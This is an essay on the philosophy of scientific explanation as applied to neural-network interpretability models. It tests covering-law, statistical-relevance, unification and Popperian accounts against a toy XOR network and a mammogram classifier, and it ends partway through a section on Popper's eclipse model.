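# What kind of explanation interpretability models of neural networks provide

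## Neural networks, interpretability models and what is to be explained

An interpretability model is a simplified description or system that researchers build to account for what a trained neural network does. It may be a short formula that roughly reproduces the network's outputs, or a diagram of the few internal parts that seem to carry out some task. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes a description an explanation, and they still disagree about whether an explanation must cite laws or causes, or even be true. Interpretability researchers rarely say which side they take. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that looks for mechanisms inside networks, do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

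### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation made of small units. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the standard description of a unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice for the function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer gives the output, which might be a score for each animal that a photograph could show. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

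The weights of a real network are set by training rather than by hand. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples to reduce a measure of error called the loss. After training, the weights are fixed, and together with the network's wiring they determine its output for any input.

Here is a network small enough to run on paper. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output:

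h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and otherwise 0. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR. Jurafsky and Martin adapt the network from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Their version adds one more ReLU, on the output, which makes no difference in these four cases. They also stipulated the weights. Unlike a real network, this one was never trained, and its designers knew what it was for before they wrote it down.

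### Why knowing every weight is not enough

The toy network has nine parameters, including the biases that are zero. A large language model has billions, and anyone with the file can read every one. In a sense, then, the developers already know everything about the network. Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain in *Philosophy of science at sea* that this does not amount to understanding it, because so many units interact that scientists cannot easily match the activity inside to features that people recognise in the data.

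The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a computation epistemically opaque if it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. He also argues that deep networks are representationally opaque, meaning that they carry information about their subject implicitly and spread over many units, in a form that is hard to inspect. Someone with unlimited time could work through all the arithmetic behind one classified photograph and still not know whether the result depended on the animal's ears or on the snow in the background.

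In a 2020 paper that Beisbart and Räz discuss, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that because a neural network is a causal system, a causal explanation of its outputs already exists. That explanation is very hard to understand, so people need an *interpretation*, a second explanation that makes the first easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz reply that this is a stipulation about words. Computer scientists work hard at explainability, which would be odd if they already had it, and they start with a model whose behaviour puzzles them, not with an explanation they want to interpret.

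That reply seems right about how people talk but doesn't quite settle the matter, since the computer scientists might just be working towards an explanation they can follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* has a more helpful comparison. Most theorists agree that a set of statements can be true, accurate and well supported without explaining anything. The entry's example is a bird guidebook, whose account of what a species looks like is "merely descriptive" and gives biologists no reason why it looks that way. A printout of weights is similarly true and unenlightening, but one can calculate the output from the weights and an input, whereas little follows from a list of plumage colours. Theories of explanation disagree about whether being able to calculate an outcome is enough to explain it.

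### The kinds of interpretability model

Researchers who find the full set of weights useless build something smaller. These are the main kinds.

- A surrogate model is a simple model that researchers fit so that its outputs approximate the network's. The method LIME does this in the neighbourhood of a single input, and can return, say, a photograph with all but the most important pixels blacked out.
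- A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that mattered most to the output, such as one patch of skin in a photograph that a network classified as melanoma.
- A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property off the activations of a hidden layer, for instance whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.
- A sparse-autoencoder dictionary comes from a second network, which learns to rewrite the target network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list. An entry, or feature, might be active on legal prose and on almost nothing else.
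- A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers hold responsible for one task, such as making a verb agree with its subject.
- A replacement model is a version of the network in which researchers have swapped some components for more readable ones, so that they can trace how an answer arises in the substitute.

Interpretability models differ in how much they describe the inside of the network. A surrogate model approximates the network's outputs without describing how the network computes them. LIME, for example, needs no access to the network's weights, and even a surrogate that matches the network's outputs perfectly might compute them in an entirely different way.

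Probes examine a network's internal activations, but their results are easy to overrate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers in the hidden layers. The comparison is useful because reading a temperature does not show that the temperature is doing anything. Millière and Buckner make the same point, noting that this sort of decoding is correlational. It can show that information is present in the activations, but not whether the network relies on it. To find out, researchers have to alter the activations. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues, who erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that the model became worse at subject–verb agreement.

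Dictionaries and circuits involve stronger claims. Early work looked for single neurons whose activity matched something a person could name, usually in images. But representations do not always align with single neurons, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) presents sparse autoencoders as one response. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find a dictionary of better units of description. Circuits are supposed to be the parts of the network that produce a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a circuit may capture only some of the computation behind a behaviour, and that it can be difficult to check that the circuit suffices for the behaviour or that it is the only candidate.

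### What there is to explain

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and what explains it the explanans. In the 1948 paper that began the modern debate, Hempel and Oppenheim took the explanandum to be a sentence describing the phenomenon and the explanans to be the sentences that account for it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses a looser definition, on which an explanation answers a question of the form "Why is it the case that …?" For example, the window shattered (explanandum) because somebody threw a rock at it (explanans).

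People often leave the explanandum vague when they explain neural networks, and then argue about explanations of different things. At least four candidates are worth distinguishing.

The smallest thing to be explained is a single output. Suppose a bank's network turns down a loan application and the applicant asks why. Räz uses similar cases to show that this question can be understood in several ways. At its broadest, the question is about the whole history behind the decision, including the training data. More narrowly, the applicant may want to know why the answer was no rather than yes, and so what separates refusals from approvals. Or they may want to know only which small changes to the application would have flipped the result. A narrower question is easier to answer but leaves some things out. Someone who asks only what they should have written differently has already accepted that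 this network was the right one to use, and Räz warns that the choice of model may be what needs explaining.

A second candidate for the explanandum is a type of behaviour. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular, and it favours the verb that agrees with the subject in a great many other sentences. The explanandum is then this pattern rather than a single event. Circuits are usually proposed to explain patterns of this sort.

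Another explanandum is the whole learned function, that is, what the network outputs for every possible input. For the toy network, the function is the four rows of the table. Räz points out that this explanandum is deductively related to the smaller ones, since anyone with a full account of the function could deduce from it which changes would flip which output. But people can take in such an account only if the function is simple, and Räz argues that simplicity has no formal definition.

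The last is the network's accuracy on data it was not trained on. Knowing the function does not explain this, since one could know exactly which labels a network gives to new photographs without knowing why so many of them are correct. A circuit diagram, however good, would not explain it either. Deep networks mostly do well on new data, even though many have far more adjustable weights than the size of their training sets seems to justify. One would expect such networks to fit accidental features of their training examples and do badly on other data. Räz reports several promising proposals but no satisfactory answer. He expects the eventual explanans to be at least partly statistical, perhaps with some account of the kinds of data on which deep networks do well.

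The explanans needs to be specified as carefully as the explanandum. A saliency map explains an output using the trained network but not its training. Other work uses both the network and its training procedure to explain properties of the learned function. Räz draws a practical conclusion from the distinction between explanans and explanandum. A network's inner workings may still be relevant to the explanation that people subject to its decisions should get, even if, as is sometimes said, those workings are not what they want explained.

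### Explaining the network and explaining the world

All four of these explananda concern the network, but a scientist may care only about tumours or proteins. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, separate the two aims with the example of AlphaFold2, the DeepMind network that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had failed at that task for half a century. AlphaFold2 found correlations between sequences and structures in some 170,000 known cases, but it gives no mechanism by which proteins fold. As a result, people now know far more about which shapes proteins have, but not much more about why they fold into them.

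The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks scientists can use a neural network to understand something else without first understanding the network. In her view, they are limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon in the world, and a network that detects melanoma can improve their understanding of melanoma while remaining largely opaque. Boge and Mosig agree that such evidence is necessary but doubt that it is enough, because AlphaFold2 has a great deal of good evidence behind it and still leaves protein folding unexplained.

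Some methods serve only the second aim. When particle physicists removed certain physical information from the data of a network that was learning to tell signal from background, the network's performance collapsed. This is good evidence that the network was using that information, but Boge and Mosig observe that it doesn't show how the network acquired or stored the information. The target of an interpretability model is the network, even if someone later uses the model as a source of ideas about the world.

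### Truth and understanding

Explanation also differs from understanding, though people use the words almost interchangeably. An explanation is something one can write down, whereas understanding is a state of a person. On Jonathan Lear's reading of Aristotle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, understanding a thing requires grasping its cause or explanation as well as knowing the thing. Hempel treated understanding as a psychological by-product of having an explanation. Many philosophers now think there is more to it and connect it with abilities, such as seeing roughly what a theory implies without doing the full derivation.

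The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig retell, shows what an explanation can add to a reliable rule. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy later issued them to its sailors. For more than a hundred years afterwards, the remedy sometimes failed. People boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper, or switched to West Indian limes, and nobody could say why any of that should matter. The failures made sense once chemists had identified vitamin C. Users of a highly accurate network that nobody understands are in a position similar to the navy's.

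Factivity is the condition that the statements in an explanation must be true. This condition is hard to meet for neural networks because an explanation must also be something that people can grasp. A full account of the facts that led to an output would be true but far too large to take in, and omitting or simplifying facts to make it graspable also makes it, strictly speaking, false. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raises this problem as an objection to the whole practice of explaining black boxes with simpler models, arguing that an explanation that was right in every respect would just be the original network again. She would rather people built networks, or other models, that are simple to begin with.

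Beisbart and Räz present this as a dilemma in which explanations of deep networks are useless because they are either too complicated or false. They suggest that one way out is to require explanations to be true but relax that requirement for understanding. A simplified model could then give some understanding of a network without explaining it. They admit that this proposal is controversial. It fails if understanding something just means knowing an explanation of it, or coming close to that.

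### Where the accounts of explanation part

Boge and Mosig compare eight interpretability methods with a dozen philosophical accounts of explanation and conclude that the relation is many to many. A saliency map, for example, can help someone looking for a mechanism or someone looking for a lawlike regularity. Some critics deny that the outputs of these methods are explanations at all, since they are nothing like the claims that philosophers have in mind. A heat map is indeed not a sentence, and it can contribute to an explanans only once somebody has stated what it shows. The various accounts of explanation would judge that statement differently.

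On the deductive-nomological account, which Hempel developed, an explanation must include a law that is needed to derive what it explains. An interpretability model may offer only a generalisation about a single network with a single set of weights, which seems too narrow to count as a law. But biologists and economists also explain things with generalisations that are narrow or have exceptions, and philosophers disagree about whether to call those laws or to drop the requirement.

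Philosophers also disagree about whether an explanation must cite causes. Hempel allowed explanations that cite none, and Räz counts mathematical explanations as non-causal. Neural networks are an unusual case because the same network is both a mathematical function and a process running on a physical machine.

People disagree about whether explanations must be true, particularly when they involve simplified models. Rudin holds that they must be, while some philosophers hold that a deliberate falsehood can be part of what one understands.

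Someone who insists that an interpretability model be true must still decide how much of it has to be true. Perhaps only its predictions must be correct, or perhaps the parts it names must exist in the network, which is roughly what a scientific realist would want. The second requirement is already difficult to apply in practice to sparse-autoencoder features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites 2025 work by Leask and colleagues, according to which these features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. If two dictionaries describe the same activations about equally well but list different features, it is not obvious what would make one of them the list of features that the network has.

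## The covering-law view: deriving an output from laws and conditions

Anyone who has a network's weights and an input can calculate the output. On the covering-law view of explanation, this calculation comes close to explaining the output, if its premises include a law. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, describes the basic idea as deducing whatever one wants to explain from general laws and particular facts. Most philosophers of science have given this up as a general theory of explanation, for reasons that also matter for networks. Networks still suit it well, because scientists can rarely derive anything else so exactly.

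### The deductive and the statistical schema

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with a thermometer. Someone plunges it into hot water, and the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury has more room. Then the mercury warms up too, and it climbs because it expands more than glass does. Some of the statements in this account describe the circumstances, such as that the tube is made of glass and that it is in hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise. The general schema is:

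C1, C2, …, Ck (particular conditions)

L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)

Therefore E (the explanandum)

Deriving an output from laws and conditions is deductive-nomological (DN) explanation, which has four requirements. The explanandum (the statement of what is to be explained) must follow logically from the explanans (the statements that explain it). The explanans must contain general laws that the derivation needs. It must also have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it, and its sentences must be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only strong evidence for those sentences, but then an account could be a correct explanation until new evidence counted against it. They preferred to say that such an account had never been correct.

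The schema also covers regularities. Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth, and in this sense Newton's laws explain it. The schema also treats explanation and prediction as the same kind of argument, which explains E if we already know that E happened and predicts E if we don't. By this standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. For example, "The car turned over because a tyre blew out" doesn't give enough information to have predicted the accident.

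Some laws give only probabilities. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) puts explanations based on these laws in a separate category, inductive-statistical (IS) explanation. *Axe the X in XAI* (Páez) describes an IS explanation as an argument with two premises, a statistical law of the form p(P|Q) = r and the fact that this case is a Q. The conclusion, which has support r, is that the case is a P. The number r must be high, so that the premises give one reason to expect the outcome. Physicists had come to accept some statistical laws as basic, and Hempel thought statistical explanation was complete in its own way rather than a failed deduction.

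### Deriving a classification

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that both schemas apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. Their example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to classify the density of breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. It uses the ResNet-18 architecture, with 17 convolution layers (which apply small filters across the image) and a final fully connected layer. Erasmus and colleagues report that the researchers had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, and used 41,479 for training and 8,977 for testing. On the test images, the network's classifications matched expert assessments 77% of the time across four density categories, and 87% of the time with only two categories, dense and non-dense. In clinical use, the figures were 90% and 94%.

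Suppose the network classifies an image as dense. Erasmus and colleagues give a DN explanation that lists every weight and connection as law-like premises about how the network turns inputs into outputs. A further premise is the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. The particular facts are the numbers that encode the image, and the classification follows from these premises and facts. Erasmus and colleagues also include the output value in the information about the image. Taken literally, this would put the conclusion among the premises, but the deduction doesn't need the output value.

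The toy network is small enough to show the whole derivation. Suppose both inputs are 1 and someone asks why the output is 0.

L1: for any inputs, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

L2: for any inputs, h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

L3: for any inputs, y = h1 − 2·h2

C: x1 = 1 and x2 = 1

From L1 and C, h1 = ReLU(2) = 2. From L2 and C, h2 = ReLU(1) = 1. From L3, y = 2 − 2·1 = 0, which is the explanandum.

If L1 to L3 count as laws, this derivation meets all four conditions for any machine that really has these weights. It also improves on the burst tyre explanation, because anyone with the premises could have predicted the output. The second unit comes on only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 then cancels the first unit's contribution. Reading this, someone may feel that they see why the output was 0, but it is a comment on the derivation, and a derivation with billions of weights doesn't include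 such a comment.

### Complexity and the indefeasibility thesis

Erasmus and colleagues argue that making an explanation of a phenomenon more complex doesn't make the phenomenon any less explainable. They call this the "indefeasibility thesis" and apply it to neural networks. In a DN explanation, if x follows from a law L and some observations E, it still follows when L is replaced with a longer list of laws that together entail L. For example, one can explain why a steel bearing rolled across a table by saying that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and that someone brought a magnet close. Adding friction, the initial distance and the equations for the force on the bearing makes the explanation harder to follow, but it is still a deduction from laws.

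Erasmus and colleagues reject the common claim that networks become less explainable as they become more accurate. They argue that the networks become harder to understand instead. Whether someone understands an explanation depends partly on that person, so an engineer may follow one that a radiologist can't. For Erasmus and colleagues, being able to explain something is necessary for understanding it but not sufficient.

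The thesis seems right about deduction, because length doesn't make a valid argument invalid. It is less convincing for IS explanation. Suppose a network agrees with radiologists on 95% of mammograms, and someone cites this to explain why it agreed on a particular one. If that image turns out to come from an old scanner, and the network agrees on only 30% of that scanner's images, the support falls from 0.95 to 0.3. Erasmus and colleagues accept that additions can change the support, and would call the result a less successful explanation. But if r has to be high, the result no longer explains the agreement at all.

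### Interpretation as a second explanation

If networks already have explanations, interpretability research must do something other than find them. Erasmus and colleagues hold that it turns an explanation that is hard to understand (the interpretandum) into one that is easier to understand (the interpretans), and they draw three distinctions among ways of doing this.

An explanation consists of an explanans, an explanandum and a process that connects them. A total interpretation changes all three, while a partial one leaves at least one unchanged. For example, if a variable v appears throughout an explanation and someone finds that it stands for tissue that looks white on the image, they can rewrite every part accordingly, which gives a total interpretation. A partial interpretation usually explains the same explanandum with a new explanans. It can also keep both the explanans and the explanandum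 and look for a shorter deduction, which would be useful for the computer-checked proof of the four colour theorem.

An interpretation can also be global or local. One explanation is local relative to another if it explains a subset of what the other explains. For example, if a network computes the absolute value |x|, then for positive inputs we can use the simpler rule that the output equals the input. Similarly, the toy network copies x1 when x2 is 0.

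The last distinction is between approximation and isomorphism. An approximative interpretation replaces the network's function f with a surrogate g that is close to it, for instance one for which the squared difference (f(x) − g(x))², summed over the inputs, is small. An isomorphic interpretation has the same structure as the network in a more familiar form. For the toy network, "output 1 if any input is on" is an approximation that is right for three of the four possible inputs. The decision tree "if x1 is 0, output x2, and otherwise output 1 − x2" is right for all four. Trees can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but the trees that match useful networks tend to be so large that they lose much of the clarity they were meant to provide. Even the existence of an exact equivalent doesn't make a network easier to understand unless one has that equivalent, just as a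 sentence in an unfamiliar language is no clearer for having an English translation one hasn't seen.

Many actual methods combine these. LIME, for example, is both local and approximative.

This theory requires the interpretans to be an explanation, but Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth condition requires explanations to be true, and "Output 1 if any input is on" is false of the toy network. Páez supports this objection with Rudin's argument that a simpler model must be wrong somewhere. Since Erasmus and colleagues also want explanations to be accurate, he concludes that, by their own standards, surrogate models can't count as explanations.

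Local and isomorphic interpretations can survive this, because they can be exactly true. Some approximations can perhaps survive it too, as an example of Hempel's suggests. Someone heats a copper rod and stretches it at the same time. The law that copper lengthens when heated explains why the rod got longer, but not why it got longer by a particular amount. Suppose, similarly, that researchers had proved that the network's score for "dense" is within 0.1 of a linear surrogate's score for all images close to a certain mammogram. If the surrogate gives the mammogram 0.8, the network's score must be at least 0.7. The proven bound is a true premise that helps explain why the network classified the mammogram as dense, though not why it gave that exact score. LIME provides a surrogate but doesn't guarantee any such bound, so its users lack the true premise.

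### Irrelevant premises and backward derivations

Now add a third hidden unit to the toy network, h3 = ReLU(x1), and set its outgoing weight to zero:

y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3

For the input (1,1), h3 is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, as before. A DN explanation that lists every weight now includes the premise that h3 = ReLU(x1). The deduction is valid and the premise is true, but the premise is irrelevant to the output, which would be the same whatever h3 computed.

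A derivation can need all its laws and still include an irrelevant unit. If h3 appears only in a separate premise, one can cross that premise out. But somebody could build h3 into the only law they use, such as "Any network with h1, h2 and an h3 that copies x1 at zero weight gives 0 for the input (1,1)." This law is true and general, and the derivation needs it.

Henry Kyburg's example of hexed salt illustrates the problem. All salt that a magician has hexed dissolves in water. This salt has been hexed, so it dissolves. The argument fits the schema, but the hex has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves. Erasmus and colleagues answer that irrelevant additions make an explanation worse, but that only a false claim, such as that all and only hexed salt dissolves, would destroy it. They add that the complexity of highly accurate networks is not irrelevant in the way the hex is.

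That last step seems hasty. Researchers propose circuits because much of a network appears to make little difference to a given task. People mostly want an interpretability model to distinguish the parts that matter from the parts that don't. A full list of weights includes both, and the DN schema gives no way to tell them apart.

The schema also allows derivations that run in the wrong direction. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the elevation of the sun and the laws of optics, but the height explains the shadow, not the reverse. Similarly, h2 in the toy network is 1 only for the input (1,1), so one can deduce from L2 and h2 = 1 that both inputs were on. But h2 does not explain why they were on. Probes also support inferences in this direction, from activations back to a property of the input.

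The usual diagnosis is that the schema leaves out causes. Erasmus and colleagues grant that James Woodward's interventionism, which holds that explanations show what would change if something else changed, may help with relevance. They don't adopt it, because they think it brings in pragmatic standards such as whether an explanation is deep or satisfying.

### Whether a list of weights can be a law

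Páez objects that the schema doesn't apply to networks. He thinks the thesis that opaque networks are explainable is trivial if an "explanation" is whatever produces the output, known or unknown, and false if an explanation is a true text that somebody could write down.

One of his arguments is that a list of weights is a long conjunction of singular facts about one artefact, not a law. He quotes Hempel's remark that lawlike sentences are not "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". The argument has some force, but nobody has a good definition of a law that would settle it. In *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, Wesley Salmon counts characterising law-sentences among the most vexing problems for the DN model.

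In Hempel and Oppenheim's example, "Every apple in this basket is red" is true and general in form, but it doesn't explain why an apple taken from the basket is red. They suggest this is because it covers only a fixed, finite set of objects and because it refers to a particular thing, the basket. Neither reason is decisive. They are willing to accept "All sixteen ice cubes in this tray are below 10 °C" as lawlike, despite its finite scope, because it follows from broader laws, and a true generalisation about free fall on the moon is a law even though it mentions the moon. They call such laws derivative, and say that only fundamental laws may not mention particular objects.

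"For every input, this network computes f" looks more like the claim about the moon than the claim about the apples, because it implies what the network would have computed for inputs that nobody supplied. The toy network's equations also apply to inputs outside the four-row table. For the input (0.5, 0.5), they give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and so an output of 1. A summary of four observations would not imply that output. So the claim seems general enough to be a derivative law, if there is something more fundamental to derive it from.

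If the weights are singular facts, as Páez argues, they belong among the conditions instead of in the law. The law is then a rule that mentions no particular network: in any network of ReLU units, each unit's activation is ReLU applied to the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias. The output 0 still follows from this law, the nine parameters, the wiring and the input (1,1).

The rule is certainly general, but it may just be the definition of such a network. Hempel and Oppenheim count even "A rose is a rose" as lawlike, but they require the laws in an explanation of an empirical fact to have some factual content between them. If so, the explanation also needs an empirical law, such as "A working computer that runs this file carries out the arithmetic the file specifies." This law is not quite exact, since computers round numbers and sometimes fail. So the network's output has a covering-law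 explanation, but its only empirical law is about computers rather than neural networks, and would work equally well in an explanation of a figure in a spreadsheet.

Páez also argues that the schema leaves out explanations of the whole network, because the accounts that Erasmus and colleagues use explain individual facts, and the function a network has learned isn't an individual fact. Hempel and Oppenheim did want to explain regularities such as Galileo's law, but they lacked a definition that worked for such cases, as they admit in a footnote that Páez points to. Their difficulty was that one can deduce Kepler's laws from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law, but this deduction explains nothing.

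That is a real gap in the theory, but it doesn't make every derivation of a regularity suspect. Write s for x1 + x2. When s is between 0 and 1, the second hidden unit is off and the output is s. When s is above 1, the output is s − 2(s − 1), which is 2 − s. The output is therefore 0 at s = 0, 1 at s = 1, and 0 at s = 2. So with inputs of 0 or 1, the output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, which derives the whole table from premises that don't include it.

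Finally, Páez argues that nobody can verify the parameters. He cites the textbook notion of identifiability. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters, and deep networks usually aren't. In the toy network, swapping the two hidden units, along with their outgoing weights, reorders the parameters but leaves the function the same. Doubling the weights and bias going into h1 and halving the weight coming out also leaves every output unchanged. Páez concludes that one can't know which of the equivalent networks produced an output, and so can't write a true description of that network.

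This argument confuses inferring the parameters from data or behaviour, which is often impossible for the reason he gives, with reading them from the file where the developers stored them, which is easy. Páez writes that there is no direct access to the hidden layers. That is true for a customer who can only send inputs to a company's server, but not for the company or for anyone who has downloaded the model. It also doesn't matter that other settings would have given the same output, because the truth condition requires the premises to be true of this network, not to be the only premises that would have worked.

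He is more convincing when he says that people can't make sense of the connection between the weights and the input features, because the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. But this objection is about understanding, and Erasmus and colleagues would agree with it. Of his two objections to their view, the charge of triviality seems stronger.

### Laws about many networks

A more interesting covering-law explanation would use laws that are about neural networks and that researchers had to discover. The best-known candidates are scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate a network's loss to its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D, often in this form:

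loss = c + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here c, A, B, a and b are constants. Anyone who knows their values can estimate a network's loss before training it, so the formula has the predictive force that Hempel and Oppenheim wanted.

It is less clear that a scaling formula is a law in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense. Its constants depend on the architecture and the kind of data, so with those constants filled in, it holds for one family of networks and is at best a derivative law. A derivative law has to be derived from a more fundamental theory, and Räz wrote in 2024 that there was as yet no consolidated theory of deep learning. In the 1770s Bode's formula fitted the distances of the known planets from the sun, but it didn't fit Neptune, which was discovered later. Hempel and Oppenheim say that the formula had therefore never been a law. Like astronomers before Neptune's discovery, someone who extends a scaling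 curve to much larger networks may have very good evidence but can't yet say whether the curve is a law.

Even a perfect scaling law would explain only an average over many predictions. It wouldn't help explain why a network classified one mammogram as dense, or why a language model favours "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

Mathematical theorems are another possible source of generality. An early result shows that a network with a certain kind of activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain to any desired accuracy. Other work shows that, for some simple linear networks and some kinds of data, training never gets stuck in a poor local solution. These results hold exactly, but Räz classifies them as how-possibly explanations because they show that networks can represent a function or reach a good solution under assumptions that practical networks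 often don't meet. In the DN schema, the general premise is true, but the conditions are often false of the network being explained.

### Statistical explanations of accuracy

Erasmus and colleagues use the IS schema to explain something else, the network's accuracy. They treat details of the training process as statistical laws and the nature of the training data as particular facts. These laws and facts explain the accuracy if they make accurate outputs probable.

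Páez replies that inductive-statistical explanation was meant for individual events, and that it is unclear how details about training could be statistical laws. The first objection is easy to answer, because Hempel also recognised deductive-statistical explanation, which deduces a statistical regularity from statistical laws, and an accuracy rate is such a regularity. It is much harder to say what the laws are.

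The mammogram network shows how easily a premise that predicts without explaining can take the place of laws. The network agreed with the experts on 77% of 8,977 test images. If these are a random sample of independent cases, the agreement rate on other images from the same source is very probably within about one percentage point of 77%. The test result then strongly supports a prediction of how well the network will do on new images, but it doesn't explain why the network does that well. Páez makes a similar point about individual outputs. Saying that a reliable cat detector will very probably recognise the next cat only repeats that the detector is reliable.

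The IS schema applies more naturally to token sampling, which neither side mentions. Páez says that an IS explanation can't rest on the parameters because a trained model doesn't behave randomly. But programs that run language models often draw the next token at random from the probabilities that the network supplies. Suppose the network gives "are" a probability of 0.97 and the program prints "are". The weights, the text so far and the rule for drawing tokens then give this outcome a support of 0.97, which meets Hempel's requirement of high support. If the program instead prints "is", which had a probability of 0.02, the outcome has no IS explanation, even though the process was the same and we know just as much about it.

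In Wesley Salmon's statistical-relevance account, an outcome is explained by the factors that change its probability, whether or not the resulting probability is high. This excludes the spell from an explanation of why hexed salt dissolves, since a spell doesn't change the chance that salt dissolves. The account also fits an example that Erasmus and colleagues classify as inductive-statistical (IS), in which a mutated *BRCA1* gene explains a patient's breast cancer by making it more probable.

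Räz (2022) applied this account to deep learning. Salmon wanted to divide cases into classes so that, within each class, no further factor changes the probability of the outcome. Räz shows that such a division corresponds to a minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the outcome. According to the information bottleneck theory, which is disputed, training moves a network toward such a summary by discarding whatever in the input doesn't help predict the label. For the toy network, the classes would be {(0,0), (1,1)} and {(0,1), (1,0)}. Unlike a list of weights, this division shows which differences between inputs matter. However, it doesn't solve the flagpole problem, because statistical relevance is symmetric. The length of the shadow changes the probability of the flagpole's height, and vice versa.

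### Explanation as unification

Philip Kitcher kept the idea that explanations are deductions, but he judged whether an argument explains by looking at the whole body of science rather than at the argument alone. On his account, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few argument patterns. A pattern has placeholders and instructions for filling them in. In Newton's mechanics, for example, the placeholders stand for the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies in question, so the same pattern covers planets, projectiles and tides.

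Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, argues that the complexity of networks does make them less explainable on Kitcher's account. Kitcher's theory favours arguments that derive a wide range of conclusions from few premises, provided the instructions for constructing those arguments are strict. The mammogram network does badly on both counts, because its conclusions concern only breast tissue and the premises include every weight in 18 layers.

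Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation from a less unified set of patterns is still an explanation, though it doesn't advance understanding as much. This preserves the indefeasibility thesis but creates a serious problem. Kitcher could dismiss the hexed-salt argument because it isn't part of the set of arguments that unifies best. If arguments from inferior sets also count as explanations, so does the hexed-salt argument.

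Their stronger argument is that one should judge unification at the level of theories. Researchers use the same methods, such as gradient descent, to analyse many different systems, and the ResNet-18 architecture can sort images into over 1,000 categories. Treating the weights as conditions rather than laws strengthens this argument. Prasetya counts each weight as part of the pattern, and so finds an enormous number of premises. If the weights are instead values one fills in, a single short pattern covers every ReLU network, much as Newton's pattern covers every collection of bodies, however many masses one has to enter.

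Networks may be explainable on Kitcher's account, but the pattern that unifies them is the rule for computing a network's output. That rule applies equally to a network that grades mammograms well and to one with random weights. To explain what the trained network does differently, one would need to find some organisation in its weights, and the covering-law view includes no criterion for what to look for.

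## Popper: simplified models set in motion by universal laws

The philosopher Karl Popper agreed with Hempel that scientists explain a single event, such as a comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994, by deducing it from laws and particular conditions. But he thought they best explain a recurring kind of event with a simplified model, and that every such model is false. This makes his account worth trying on circuits and surrogates, which leave out most of the network.

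### The lunar eclipse

Popper's essay *The Rationality Principle* (1967) contrasts two questions about the moon. The first, when the next lunar eclipse will occur, is about a singular event, and an astronomer can answer it from laws and initial conditions without a model. The second, why eclipses keep happening and only at full moon, is about a type of event. Knowing the planets' positions today doesn't help much with the second question, since eclipses have happened with the planets in many different arrangements.

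Popper answers the second question with a model in which a fixed lamp stands for the sun, a little wooden earth circles the lamp and a little moon circles the earth. The earth's shadow can fall on the moon only at full moon, when the earth is between the lamp and the moon. Popper insists that the planes of the two circles must be tilted relative to each other, because otherwise there would be an eclipse at every full moon. With the tilt, the moon usually passes above or below the shadow.

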